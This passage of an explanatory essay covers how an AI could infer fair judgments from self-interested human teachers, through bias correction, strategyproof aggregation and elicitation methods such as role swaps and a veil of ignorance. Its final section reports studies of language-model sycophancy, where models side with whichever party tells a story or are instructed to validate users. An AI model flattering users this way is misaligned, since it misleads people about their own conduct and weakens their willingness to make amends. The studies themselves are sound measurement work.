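The missing average is one case of a more general problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an AI that knows exactly what a person would do in every situation and must infer her values from that alone. They model her as a set of values and a *planner*, which contains all her biases and turns those values into actions.

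Any set of values can explain a person's actions if it is paired with a suitable planner, the process that turns values into actions. When a night worker asks for $66,000, she may think $66,000 is fair and have no bias. She may think $60,000 is fair and add $6,000 in her own favour. Or she may think $70,000 is fair and ask for $4,000 less so as not to seem greedy. Even complete knowledge of her behaviour wouldn't rule out any of these.

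Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and argue that this doesn't help. Three absurd pairs are about as simple as any can be:

- she values nothing, and just happens to act as she does;
- she values doing exactly what she does, and does it perfectly;
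- she values the opposite of everything she does, and always fails.

A realistic description has to specify how strong each of her biases is in each situation, so it is longer than these. Reversing both her values and her planner also leaves its length almost unchanged. The AI therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish what she wants from the exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an AI needs "normative assumptions" about what people probably value and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They don't think this is hopeless. People judge each other's irrationality all the time and often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions.

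The experiments on fairness also rely on such an assumption, that the fair amount doesn't depend on who is asked. Without it, Messick and Sentis's subjects could simply value ten hours of work more when it is their own, without being biased. The researchers made this assumption rather than deriving it from the data, and it determines only how much bias differs between the roles.

### Learning a bias from data

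An AI that starts with some assumptions may be able to learn the rest. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this with simulated agents that moved around a grid towards rewards. Some agents were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some misjudged the risk of slipping. A neural network had to work out from their movements which squares they valued. Its score was the share of the maximum possible reward that a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred values.

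| What the network assumed or learned | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assumed that agents are perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| Assumed that agents are rational apart from random errors | 79.7% |
| Learned the bias from tasks where it knew the agents' values | 89.5% |
| Learned the bias after starting from near-rationality | 86.4% |
| Learned the bias with neither of these aids | 2.6% |

Learning the bias worked better than assuming the wrong one, but only when the network started from known values or from the assumption that the agent was nearly rational. For an agent with no bias, learning did worse than using an exact model of the agent's planning, scoring about 87% compared with 98.1%. Shah and colleagues recommend a compromise between learning everything and relying on what psychologists already know about people. They didn't test the method on people.

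To do the same with fairness, an AI could start with cases where the answer is hardly in doubt, such as two people who did identical work. It could measure how far each teacher's verdict departs from that answer when she has a stake, then subtract the same amount in harder cases. This works only if her bias is equally large in both kinds of case. Thompson and Loewenstein argue that the bias grows with ambiguity, so it is probably smallest in the cases where the AI could measure it, which would make the correction too small in the harder ones.

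A known bias can even make it easier to learn what a person wants. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a person who must choose between walking towards a reward and keeping away from a hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward she prefers, so her choice reveals nothing about her preference. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the reward she likes more, so an AI that knows she is over-optimistic can infer her preference.

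Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a slightly wrong model of a bias can do almost any amount of damage if the error falls on exactly the actions that the AI happened to observe. They also prove that the damage grows at most in proportion to the error under a condition that many ordinary biases satisfy. The condition is roughly that once a rising value has made an option less attractive, a further rise must not make it more attractive again. Their tests with simulated agents and with human data agreed with this second result. In the additive model, an AI that overestimates everyone's bias by $1,000 gets the shared view wrong by $1,000, which is tolerable provided the real bias is something like a fixed amount.

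*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines what an AI can learn by watching and what requires it to intervene. It models a user who repeatedly chooses among options and misperceives some of the results. Suppose a restaurant serves a good meal 60% of the time, and the user remembers half of the bad meals as good. She will behave just like an unbiased person whose restaurant is good 80% of the time, so someone who sees only where she eats can't tell the two apart. In simulations, classifiers that saw up to 800 choices did no better than guessing.

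A simulated observer could detect a bias that depended on what the user already believed by making an option fail repeatedly. Unbiased users gave the option up, while users with a strong confirmation bias kept choosing it. Sixteen forced failures were usually enough to tell them apart. The same test can reveal nothing about a fixed bias. Biechy and colleagues think that even 16 failures would be far too disruptive for real people, and that AI systems should never fabricate outcomes. A night worker's bias towards her own shift may be closer to the fixed kind. In that case, the AI could collect her verdicts about night bonuses for years without learning how large the bias is, and would have to vary her stake to find out.

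### Subtracting a bias or lowering a weight

Once the AI has an estimate of the bias, it can subtract the estimate from the verdict, count the verdict for less, or do both. Subtracting deals with the average lean of people in a teacher's position. It leaves two sources of error: the noise in her answer, with variance σ², and the difference between her own lean and the average, with variance τ². If these are independent, her corrected figure has an error variance of

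*V* = σ² + τ².

Suppose the AI gives Hana's corrected figure a weight of *w* and Ivo's a weight of 1 − *w*. If their errors are independent too, the variance of the result is

*w*²*V*(Hana) + (1 − *w*)²*V*(Ivo).

This is smallest when *w* × *V*(Hana) = (1 − *w*) × *V*(Ivo), so each weight should be proportional to 1/*V*, or

weight ∝ 1/(σ² + τ²).

In an invented example, Hana knows night work well, so the noise in her answer has a standard deviation of only $3,000. Night workers lean towards their own shift by $6,000 on average, with a standard deviation of $4,000 between individuals. Ivo has no lean but knows little about night work, so the noise in his answer has a standard deviation of $5,000. With amounts in thousands of dollars, *V* is 3² + 4² = 25 for Hana and 5² + 0² = 25 for Ivo, so their answers deserve equal weight even though only Hana has a stake.

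Hana asked for $70,000 and Ivo for $50,000. The last column below is the root-mean-square error, a measure of how far the method typically misses.

| Method | Hana's weight | Night shift receives | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude Hana | 0% | $50,000 | $5,000 |
| Lower her weight without subtracting | 29% | $55,800 | $4,200 |
| Subtract $6,000 and weight by noise alone | 74% | $60,300 | $3,900 |
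| Subtract $6,000 and weight by noise and bias | 50% | $57,000 | $3,500 |

The second row treats the whole $6,000 as a possible error, which adds 6² to Hana's variance. Doing both is best here, but only because the estimate of $6,000 is right. If night workers were unbiased on average, the typical error would be about $4,600 in the last row and $3,800 in the second. An AI that is unsure of the size or direction of a bias should therefore rely more on weights.

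Weighting can't remove a lean that all the teachers share. If they are all night workers who lean by $6,000, every weighted average of their figures is $6,000 too high. The formula can also give large groups too much weight, because it assumes that errors are independent. Under that assumption, the typical error of an average from 100 night workers would be $500. But if the $4,000 uncertainty is about their shared lean, the error stays at about $4,000 however many of them the AI asks. The group then deserves only about one and a half times the weight of a single member.

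The AI can refine the estimate for an individual. Suppose Hana judges several cases with and without a stake, and her answers suggest a lean of $10,000, with a standard error of $3,000. The group's average is $6,000. The best estimate lies between them, and her own answers should count for

τ²/(τ² + error²) = 16/(16 + 9) = 64%,

which gives $8,560. Statisticians call this *shrinkage*, because it pulls an uncertain individual estimate towards the group's average. *PEBS* (2026) applies shrinkage to the individual raters who help to train language models. The usual practice of pooling everyone's ratings, it points out, produces a model of an average rater who matches no actual person.

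Other ways of weighting raters ignore their stakes, and can fail when raters are self-serving. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests giving less weight to raters whose answers change with time, wording or question order. This would catch careless raters, but a night worker who always adds $6,000 for her own shift would get an excellent score. Another method estimates people's ability from the pattern of everyone's answers. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) warns that such estimates may be biased against people who hold valid minority views. In a factory with 80 day workers and 20 night workers, this method could rate the night workers as incompetent.

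### Errors in measuring stakes

All of these corrections require the AI to know who has a stake, and it will often be wrong about that. A spectator may be married to a night worker, and someone on the night payroll may be about to change jobs. Suppose a stake really adds $6,000 to a verdict, and the AI misclassifies 20% of the people on each of its two lists.

| | People the AI lists as having a stake | People it lists as having none |
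|---|---|---|
| Share who really have one | 80% | 20% |
| Average excess in their verdicts | $4,800 | $1,200 |

The AI sees a gap of $3,600 and takes it to be the effect of having a stake. After it subtracts $3,600 from everyone on the first list, the two lists agree, but both are still $1,200 too high. Random mistakes about who has a stake therefore make the bias look smaller than it is, and the AI includes the rest in its idea of what is fair. The agreement between the lists may also give it false confidence.

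Knowledge that comes with a stake has the opposite effect and makes the correction too large. If night workers name a figure $6,000 higher because of interest and another $2,000 higher because of what they know about the work, the AI will measure a gap of $8,000 and subtract all of it. Collecting more verdicts would make the AI more confident in the $8,000 estimate without correcting the error.

### Teachers who know about the discount

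So far, the teachers have answered sincerely. Suppose Hana learns that the AI subtracts $6,000 from her figure and averages the result with Ivo's $50,000. If she wants the night shift to receive $66,000, she can ask for $88,000. She could also claim to work days, if the AI relies on people to report their own stakes. If it measures her personal bias by comparing her verdicts with and without a stake, she can shrink the difference by being generous to strangers in cases that don't affect her.

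*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) is about AI systems that learn from several people who each want to steer the result. The paper includes a proof that a single strategic person can make one existing method perform almost arbitrarily badly in the worst case. In the paper's example, a person who disagrees with everyone else greatly overstates a preference about something nobody cares about, because this gives that person more influence over the rest.

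A method is *strategyproof* if nobody can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, with *k* people, every strategyproof method does *k* times worse in the worst case than the policy that is best for people on average. The proof uses a classic theorem that a strategyproof voting rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Both kinds of rule can turn out badly for nearly everyone.

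Under further assumptions about which outcomes are possible, they find a method that is approximately strategyproof and approaches the best policy as the numbers of people and answers grow. The method takes a median of what people seem to want, with some caution to allow for uncertainty. In the simplest case, each person names a single number. If five teachers name $46,000, $50,000, $54,000, $58,000 and $70,000, the median is $54,000. If the last of them asks for $100,000 instead, the average rises from $55,600 to $61,600, but the median is still $54,000.

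Taking the median removes the reason to exaggerate, but it doesn't correct sincere bias. If three of the five work nights and all three name more than the other two, the median will be a night worker's figure. Kleine Buening and colleagues also aim for the result that gives people the most of what they want on average, which isn't necessarily fair.

Subtracting a bias brings back the incentive to exaggerate that the median had removed. A night worker whose figure the AI lowers by $6,000 can cancel the correction by adding $6,000 to her answer. Giving her answer less weight doesn't have this effect if the AI uses a weighted median, the figure with half of the total weight on either side. As long as her weight doesn't depend on her answer, and she wants the result to be as close as possible to the figure she believes is fair, she can't do better than to give that figure. An AI might therefore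 prefer to subtract when the people it learns from have no influence over the outcome, and to use a weighted median with weights based on payroll records when they do.

Honest teachers may also change their answers in response to a discount. A night worker who reads about self-serving bias might lower her own figure by $6,000 to be fair to the day shift. If the AI then subtracts another $6,000, it penalises her for being careful.

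## Ways of asking that reduce or expose the bias

The corrections in the last section all start from an answer the teacher has already given. An AI that talks with its teachers can also change the question. Some ways of asking may make the verdict less biased. Others leave the bias in place but get two answers from the teacher that should agree, so any difference between them needs explaining.

### Listing the weaknesses of one's own case

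The clearest success comes from the motorcycle accident case. Babcock and colleagues had 49 pairs of business students bargain over it for points towards their course grades. In 23 of the pairs, both students read a short note after the case file. It explained that people in a dispute often overlook the weaknesses of their own case, so plaintiffs tend to be awarded less than they expect and defendants tend to owe more. The students were then asked to list the weaknesses of their own case. The other side never saw the list.

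| | No list (26 pairs) | List (23 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's guess at the award minus defendant's | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

Nine pairs without the list failed to settle, compared with one pair that had it. The remaining gap of $4,676 between the guesses could be due to chance.

With so few pairs, the true reduction in the gap could be anywhere from about $3,000 to $30,000. The note also told each side in which direction its guess was likely to be wrong, so a plaintiff could have lowered her figure without thinking about the weaknesses in her case. More importantly for an AI learning about fairness, the published results cover only the students' guesses at the award, although the students also wrote down what they considered a fair settlement. Stark and Milyavsky's law students were more biased when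 judging fairness than when predicting, so the exercise might not work as well on judgments of fairness.

An AI could ask the night worker for the weakest points in the case for a larger night bonus. Her list would be useful even if her figure didn't change, because she might mention the longer breaks on the night shift. But she can list only the weaknesses she can think of, and if the list could affect her pay, she has a reason to keep it short, which the students did not have. Spectators are harder to help this way, because someone like the night nurse at a distant hospital doesn't think of herself as having a case.

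Asking people to think about the other side has worked less well. In Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie*, Loewenstein recalls that writing an essay about the other side's point of view did not reduce the bias. Caruso, Epley and Bazerman (2006) suggest that considering other people's contributions could even make matters worse, because someone who believes she has done most of the work may notice how little the others did and feel more unfairly treated than before.

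The Program on Negotiation's *The Darker Side of Perspective Taking* describes related experiments in which some participants said how much of a scarce resource it would be fair for them to take, while others first thought about what would be fair for everyone else. *When perspective taking increases taking* (Epley, Caruso and Bazerman, 2006) reports that considering other people's views led participants to claim less as their fair share but then to take more. An AI would conclude that these people had become fairer if it learned from what they said, and less fair if it learned from what they did.

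### Warnings and appeals to neutrality

The simplest approach is to tell people about the bias. Babcock and colleagues report that in the accident case this had no effect on the size of the bias or on settlement. Students who had read about the bias expected it in the other side but seemed to think they themselves were immune.

Spamann tried appealing to neutrality instead. Over six semesters, 391 law students argued an insider-trading case in groups of three. One student represented the government, one the defendant, and one acted as the judge, with roles assigned more or less at random. In most semesters they had 15 to 30 minutes to read the materials and 10 minutes to argue. They then predicted in an anonymous survey how the Supreme Court would decide. About 50% of the government's lawyers predicted a win for the government, compared with 20% of the defendant's lawyers and 40% of the judges.

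In the last two semesters, a random half of the students first read a reminder that they had been advocates, with a request for their opinion "as a neutral, sober observer". The gap between the two sides was 26 percentage points among these students and 31 points among those who got their role in class but saw no reminder. The 26-point gap has a margin of error of 26 points, so a useful effect is still possible, but the experiment gives no sign of one.

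The reminder did seem to change the students' predictions. In those two semesters, 42% of the students who read it predicted a win for the government, compared with 24% of the others. Spamann suggests that it moved predictions in every role towards an even chance. But the two sides were still about as far apart, so an AI that saw its teachers' answers move after an appeal to neutrality could easily mistake the change for a reduction in bias.

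Breaking a judgment into parts may work better. Spamann cites an experiment by Mark Schweizer that eliminated this kind of bias. Participants gave a probability for each ingredient of a calculation and then saw what their numbers implied. An AI could do something similar with Hana, who wanted $70,000 for the night shift and $30,000 for the day shift. If she says that a night's lost sleep deserves $15, and the night-shift workers worked 1,000 nights in total, her figures justify a difference of $15,000, not the $40,000 she asked for. She might then give another reason for the larger difference, or lower her figure. However, each part is also a judgment, and she could value lost sleep too highly.

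### Education and accountability

A proper lesson might work better than a warning. *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* (Lu, Miazek and Bocian, 2025) tried one in the first of its five studies. Nearly 700 Americans typed out tongue twisters and were told they had made about twice as many mistakes as another participant, who was fictitious. A "decider", also fictitious, then took 75p from one person's bonus and 25p from the other's. The decider either unfairly took more from the other participant, who had made fewer mistakes, or fairly took more from the real one.

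Before learning the decision, half of the participants read an explanation of how self-interest affects moral judgments, with advice to judge people by whether they break norms such as fairness. They also answered two true-or-false questions to check their understanding. Everyone then rated the decider's moral character from 1 to 7.

| | Unfair decision that helped the participant | Fair decision that hurt the participant |
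|---|---|---|
| No lesson | 4.35 | 3.88 |
| Lesson | 4.06 | 4.32 |

Without the lesson, people rated the unfair decider higher than the fair one. The difference was no longer significant with the lesson, and Lu and colleagues conclude that the lesson eliminated the bias. That conclusion may be too strong, because participants who had the lesson rated the two deciders about equally, while an impartial judge should rate a decider who punishes the more accurate person clearly lower.

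The lesson also failed in a later study, in which 641 people read about someone who had cheated in an exam, taken a bribe or done something similar. Participants judged the wrongdoer more kindly when they themselves benefited from the act than when they didn't, and the lesson made no detectable difference. Lu and colleagues think the results may differ because the first study compared a fair act with an unfair one, whereas every act in the later study was wrong. The lesson's rule separates the two deciders in the first study but gives little help in ranking wrongdoers. Telling people to follow the fair rule may not help much in a dispute over a bonus either, because several respectable rules compete.

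*Accountability* means people expect to have to justify their judgments. Three of the studies, with 2,239 participants in total, tested accountability on its own. Participants expected to explain themselves in writing or in a recorded interview, and some had to base their explanation on norms of justice. None of these conditions reduced the bias, and neither did accountability in the study of 641 people. Most participants in the interview studies believed they would have to explain themselves, but they were anonymous online workers and may not have cared what an interviewer thought. Lu and colleagues also suggest that people judge first and find reasons afterwards, so that asking for reasons produces a better defence of the same judgment.

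All five studies measured opinions of a person's character, not judgments of whether a division was fair. They still give any AI reason to be careful when it asks its teachers to explain their answers. An explanation may contain facts the AI can check, but its fluency is poor evidence that the teacher is impartial.

### Choosing behind a veil of ignorance

A veil of ignorance reduces bias by hiding facts that people could use to favor themselves or their group. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) considers what principles people would choose for AI behind such a veil. Rawls's version hides people's moral beliefs as well as their position in society. An interview can't hide these from people, but an AI can hide their position in a particular case or ask them to imagine that they don't know it.

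In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) actually hid some participants' positions from them. Across five studies, they recruited 2,508 people online for a game in which four players harvested trees from separate fields, some much denser than others. Each participant played with three bots, though most didn't know they were bots. The participant chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help with the harvest. It could help the worst-off players, or it could maximize the total harvest by helping the players in the densest fields. Some participants chose before learning which field was theirs, and others chose afterwards.

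Those behind the veil more often told the assistant to help the worst off. In the second study, their odds of doing so were 2.6 times as high. The effect appeared in four of the five studies. The exception was a small study that labeled the principles "Principle A" and "Principle B" instead of describing them, and showed only charts of the results. An AI that uses a veil should therefore probably describe the principles in words. But the wording could influence the choice, since "most disadvantaged" evokes more sympathy than "as many trees as possible".

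A night worker already knows which shift she works, so she can only imagine being behind a veil of ignorance. Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*, tested an imagined veil on a question many hospitals feared they would face. A hospital has one ventilator left. A 65-year-old arrived first, and a 25-year-old moments later. Whoever gets the ventilator will live to 80. Participants said whether it would be morally acceptable to give the ventilator to the younger patient.

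Half of the participants first imagined having a 50% chance of being each patient, and said what they would want the doctor to do if they considered only their own interests. The table shows how many people then accepted giving the ventilator to the younger patient in the larger of the two studies, which had 1,256 participants.

| Participant's age | Without the veil exercise | After the veil exercise |
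|---|---|---|
| 18–30 | 66% | 62% |
| 31–59 | 47% | 61% |
| 60 and over | 33% | 62% |

The difference between age groups disappeared. However, the bottom row includes only 73 people without the exercise and 37 with it, because Huang and colleagues excluded everyone who had failed a comprehension question. Half of the older people who did the veil exercise had failed one, compared with about a tenth of the others. If everyone is included, the share among older people still rises substantially, from 33% to 55%. But the question needs simplifying before an AI relies on it, because so many older participants misunderstood it.

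The result for the youngest group is also puzzling. If self-interest had made them too willing to save the younger patient, they should have become noticeably less willing once the exercise removed that bias, but they didn't. They may have been unbiased from the start, or the exercise may have pushed everyone towards the younger patient, which would have cancelled out any correction in this group.

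### Whether the veil favours one theory of justice

The second possibility is serious because the exercise included some arithmetic. Participants were told that the older patient would gain 15 years of life and the younger one 55. A person with an even chance of being either can expect 7.5 more years if the doctor saves the older patient and 27.5 if the doctor saves the younger one. The exercise therefore gave anyone who followed this reasoning an argument for efficiency as well as a reason to ignore their own age.

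*Original position arguments* explains that Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi start from much the same thought experiment but disagree about how people behind a veil of ignorance should choose. Suppose a company can pay every worker a $500 bonus, or use a scheme that raises output and pays $900 to each worker on one shift and $300 to each worker on the other. Someone with an even chance of being on either shift would expect $600 on average from the second option. Harsanyi thought people behind the veil should treat every position as equally likely and choose the option with the best average, which favours the second if a dollar is worth the same to everyone. Rawls thought they should protect the worst-off, which favours the equal bonus.

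Stefánsson (2019) points out that Lara Buchak has used the veil to defend a view between the two, and argues that people who dislike unknown odds would choose a form of egalitarianism. An AI that tells a teacher she has a 50% chance of being on each shift has made the odds known, so it has adopted Harsanyi's version without telling her that there are others.

Not all the researchers who run these experiments treat the veil as neutral. In *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, Greene, Huang and Bazerman argue that their findings support consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best results. But a veil that gives everyone equal odds favours saving more people or more years by design. Earlier work by Huang and colleagues shows that the equal odds matter. People who imagined an equal chance of being each of ten people affected by a self-driving car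 were more willing to sacrifice its one passenger to save nine pedestrians than people who imagined a 90% chance of being the passenger. This rules out the explanation that simply doing sums caused the effect, but it does not answer the objection that equal odds favour the larger group.

János Kis (2002), in *Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, objects that Rawls's choosers know only that they want more of certain basic goods, and that the veil can't guarantee that these goods are neutral between different ways of life. Judging a cash bonus from behind a veil has the same problem if some night workers would rather work fewer nights than get more money. People behind the veil also choose based on what they would want for themselves, which leaves no obvious place for considering who earned the money.

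If a night worker's choice behind the veil differs from her ordinary verdict, an AI learns that her verdict may depend on her shift. The AI would still be unwise to treat her choice behind the veil as the unbiased answer. It can ask her once with the odds of working each shift stated and once without them, to see how much her choice depends on the kind of veil.

### Questions that expose the bias

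*Swapping the roles* is the most direct test. The AI asks the teacher to judge the same case with her position and the other party's exchanged. Weidinger and colleagues' experiment ended with something close to this. After the harvest, the researchers described a hypothetical further round, assigned each participant a random field in it and asked which principle they would choose now. Some participants who had chosen to help the worst off, and had received that help, would now be in a dense field that got none. In the second study, once their principle no longer benefited them, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept it, compared with 30% of those who had known their field.

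The veil did not make every choice more stable. Among people who had chosen the largest total harvest and now had a sparse field, only 29% of the veil group and 33% of the others kept that principle. Some of them may have changed their minds for good reasons after seeing how little the worst-off player harvested. A reversal is therefore a reason to ask another question, not yet proof of bias. A teacher who realises what the test is for can also pass it by repeating her first answer. To make this harder, the AI could ask the two versions some time apart, or begin with the swapped one.

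*Disguising the parties* does not require the teacher to imagine being someone else. In the experiment on climate costs, American and Chinese students disagreed when the case named their countries but broadly agreed when it was about a dam. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* (Hertwig, Herzog and Kozyreva, 2023) discusses orchestras that hold auditions behind a screen and have hired more women as a result.

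They also describe two ways hiding information can fail. First, other details can reveal it. A widely used algorithm chose patients for extra care without knowing their race, but it used past spending as a measure of illness, and hospitals had spent less on Black patients who were equally ill. Similarly, a night worker will recognise their own shift in a "team that sleeps in the daytime". Second, the hidden fact may be relevant. Women reoffend less often than men with similar records, so a risk score that ignores sex overestimates women's risk. Likewise, if the AI hides the lost sleep as well as the name of the shift, it is asking about an easier job than the real one.

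*Asking for the principle before revealing who gains* works like a small veil of ignorance, except that the person doesn't have to imagine not knowing which side is hers. The AI could say that one team produced more and another worked worse hours, then ask how much output and hours should each count. This resembles the accident experiment in which students learned their roles only after reading the file. It works best if the answer includes numbers, because someone who says only that hardship should count can decide later which hardships she meant. It also fails if she guesses which team is hers, or if years of night work have already shaped her principle.

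*Repeating the question later* exposes errors caused by moods, carelessness or the heat of an argument, but not bias from a steady interest. Spamann's students still favoured their own side after the argument was over, and those who had known their role for five days were about as biased as those who had known it for less than an hour. The AI learns more from repeating the question if the person's stake has changed in the meantime, for example because the worker has moved to the day shift. Even then, the old stake may influence her.

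*Asking what a neutral person would say* did not remove the bias in the accident experiments or in Thompson and Loewenstein's wage dispute. The two sides still gave different figures. As a possible explanation, Epley, Keysar and colleagues propose in *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment* that people estimate someone else's view by starting from their own and adjusting step by step. In their experiments, participants' estimates of other people's perceptions stayed close to their own. This tendency grew under time pressure and shrank when participants were paid for accuracy.

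Suppose a night worker thinks her shift should get $66,000, and people with no stake would say $58,000. When the AI asks what a neutral person would say, she starts at $66,000, knows the answer is probably lower, and stops at $63,000 because that already seems plausible. The AI can treat the $3,000 difference as the part of her bias she recognises, but her answer doesn't reveal the other $5,000, because her idea of a neutral person is biased too. Neuber's participants made a similar mistake when they guessed what others had chosen. If the AI asks a question with a checkable answer, such as what a panel of outsiders actually said, it can at least reward accuracy.

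### A conversation about a bonus

Mara works the night shift at a company that has $100,000 to divide between its shifts: $60,000 for output, $30,000 for unsocial hours and $10,000 for the cost of getting home. The AI asks her about each part, then asks again with the roles swapped.

Mara first says that the night shift should get 60% of the money, or $36,000, because it made 60% of the goods. The AI asks what would be fair if the day shift had made 60%. She says that the shifts should then split the money evenly, because the day shift would be ahead only if it had the newer machines. The AI points out that the night shift has the newer machines now. Her reason for changing the rule applies equally to the original case, so self-interest probably influenced her first verdict. When the AI asks for one rule that covers both cases, she chooses an even split, which gives her shift $30,000. She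 may have given in only to end an awkward exchange, so the AI should also ask some day workers.

Mara, who works nights, would give the night shift $20,000 for unsocial hours and the day shift, which covers most Saturdays, $10,000. The AI asks her to imagine that she works days and the present day workers work nights. She would still give $20,000 to whoever works nights, which makes her judgment more credible. But she risked nothing by saying so, since nobody is about to move her to days, and after years of night work she may overestimate what anyone should get for it.

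Mara wants the night shift to get the whole $10,000 set aside for travel home, because the buses stop at eleven. But if the two shifts changed places, she would split it evenly. Her answer reverses, as it did with the output money, so the AI asks why. She explains that most of the day workers live next to the factory and could walk home at any hour, while most of the night workers live across the river. The AI checks this against staff addresses and asks her to imagine that the people taking over the night shift also live across the river. She would then give them the full $10,000. The first swap had changed a relevant fact along with the roles, so this time her verdict had changed for a good reason.

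Mara's first answers would have given the night shift $66,000, and her final answers give it $60,000. In both cases where her verdict changed, the AI learned most by asking whether her reason for the change also applied to the original case.

### What each technique can and cannot catch

| Technique | What it reduces or detects | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| List the weaknesses of one's own case | One-sided attention to the evidence | Weaknesses the teacher doesn't know or won't admit; bias in people who don't think they have a side |
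| Warn of the bias or appeal to neutrality | No reliable reduction so far | People who think the warning applies only to others |
| Teach a rule for avoiding the bias | Neglect of a clear norm, in one study out of two | Disputes in which several fair rules compete |
| Ask for a justification | Facts the AI can check | Reasons found after the judgment |
| Break the verdict into parts | A total that the teacher's own estimates don't support | Bias in the estimates themselves |
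| Choose behind a veil | Dependence on one's position in the case | Moral beliefs formed by past positions; a theory of justice built into the stated odds |
| Swap the roles | A standard applied only when it pays | Deliberate consistency; relevant facts that change with the roles |
| Disguise the parties | Loyalty to a named group | Clues to who the parties are; relevant facts lost in the disguise |
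| Ask for the principle first | Principles chosen to fit the outcome | Vague principles; stakes the teacher can guess |
| Repeat the question later | Mood, carelessness and passing anger | Any steady bias |
| Ask what a neutral person would say | The part of the bias that the teacher recognises | The part she mistakes for neutrality |

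## How language models respond to one-sided claims about fairness

An AI that asks Mara about her bonus will probably be built on a language model, which may be *sycophantic*, meaning that it agrees with or flatters the user too readily. A sycophantic AI would support a night worker in one conversation and a day worker in the next, adopting each speaker's bias instead of correcting for it. Researchers can test for this by swapping the roles, as the AI did with Mara.

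### Models that side with both parties

In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether 11 models side with whoever is telling the story, running the tests between March and September 2025. They took 1,591 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged that none of these writers was at fault. GPT-4o rewrote each post from the other person's point of view. The models read the two versions separately and could answer only that the writer was or wasn't at fault. A model had sided with the storyteller if it said the writer wasn't at fault in both versions.

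On average, the models cleared both writers in 48% of pairs. The rate was 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5, 40% for GPT-4o and 68% for Llama-3-8B.

The benchmark also scores single replies, for example on whether they validate the writer's feelings. *FIGS* (2026) objects that these scores count warmth as sycophancy. A reply can be kind to Mara and still tell her she is asking for too much, so the paired test is more relevant here.

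*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) repeated the paired test in spring 2026 with newer models and 1,000 pairs. It tested each model through both the developers' interface (API) and the chat website.

| Model | Cleared both writers, developers' interface | Cleared both writers, chat website |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
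| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

For the first three models, the website's rate was roughly double. Klem and Peters suspect the companies give their chat products extra instructions to be warm, but could not test this. They suggest Chinese norms of social harmony may partly explain DeepSeek's lower rate on the website. That seems doubtful, since the same company offers the same model through both channels.

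These results show little progress since 2025. Through the developers' interface, the newer Claude and OpenAI models did about as badly as the older ones. However, Klem and Peters kept step-by-step reasoning off or low wherever they could control it, and reasoning may help. Wang reports in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* that DeepSeek R1, which reasons before it answers, cleared both writers in 49% of pairs, while DeepSeek V3 did so in 66%.

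### Trusting the story or pleasing the speaker

The paired test probably exaggerates the problem somewhat. Wang found that 52% of the rewritten stories had lost important details, and that counting only faithful pairs lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points. The forced choice may also inflate the rate, because a model that judges nobody at fault in a quarrel has to clear both writers.

Each version also gives only one person's account, so a judge who believed whatever she read might clear both writers, whichever of them was asking. To test how much the speaker matters, Cheng and colleagues rewrote the posts in the third person, so that the user was no longer in the story. GPT-4o's rate fell only from 40% to 35%, and Llama-3-8B's from 68% to 64%. Much of the problem may therefore come from trusting a one-sided story. Such trust would be just as harmful in the factory, where Hana's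 account of night work might leave out the longer breaks.

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, isolated the effect of who is speaking. They wrote 60 disputes over things like overhanging trees, inheritances and dirty dishes, and always gave the model both sides' accounts in full. They changed only the order of the accounts and their labels, so each account was "my side" in some prompts and "their side" in others.

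In all 60 disputes, the small model Qwen2.5-7B gave more support to a position when it was the user's own. GPT-4.1 did so on average, but leaned against the user in a minority of disputes. Its average shift was 9.34 on a log-odds scale, which multiplies the odds of taking a side by about 11,000. A model that starts out almost certain can still give the same verdict after a shift this large.

### What agreement does to the user

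Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied how such agreement affects people. In two experiments, 1,605 people imagined being a forum writer and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. They didn't know that the forum's community had blamed the writer. In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite, according to an earlier version of the paper with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

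The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were, on a scale from 1 to 7, after an agreeing reply than after a disagreeing one.

| | Imagined quarrel, first experiment | Imagined quarrel, second experiment | Own quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

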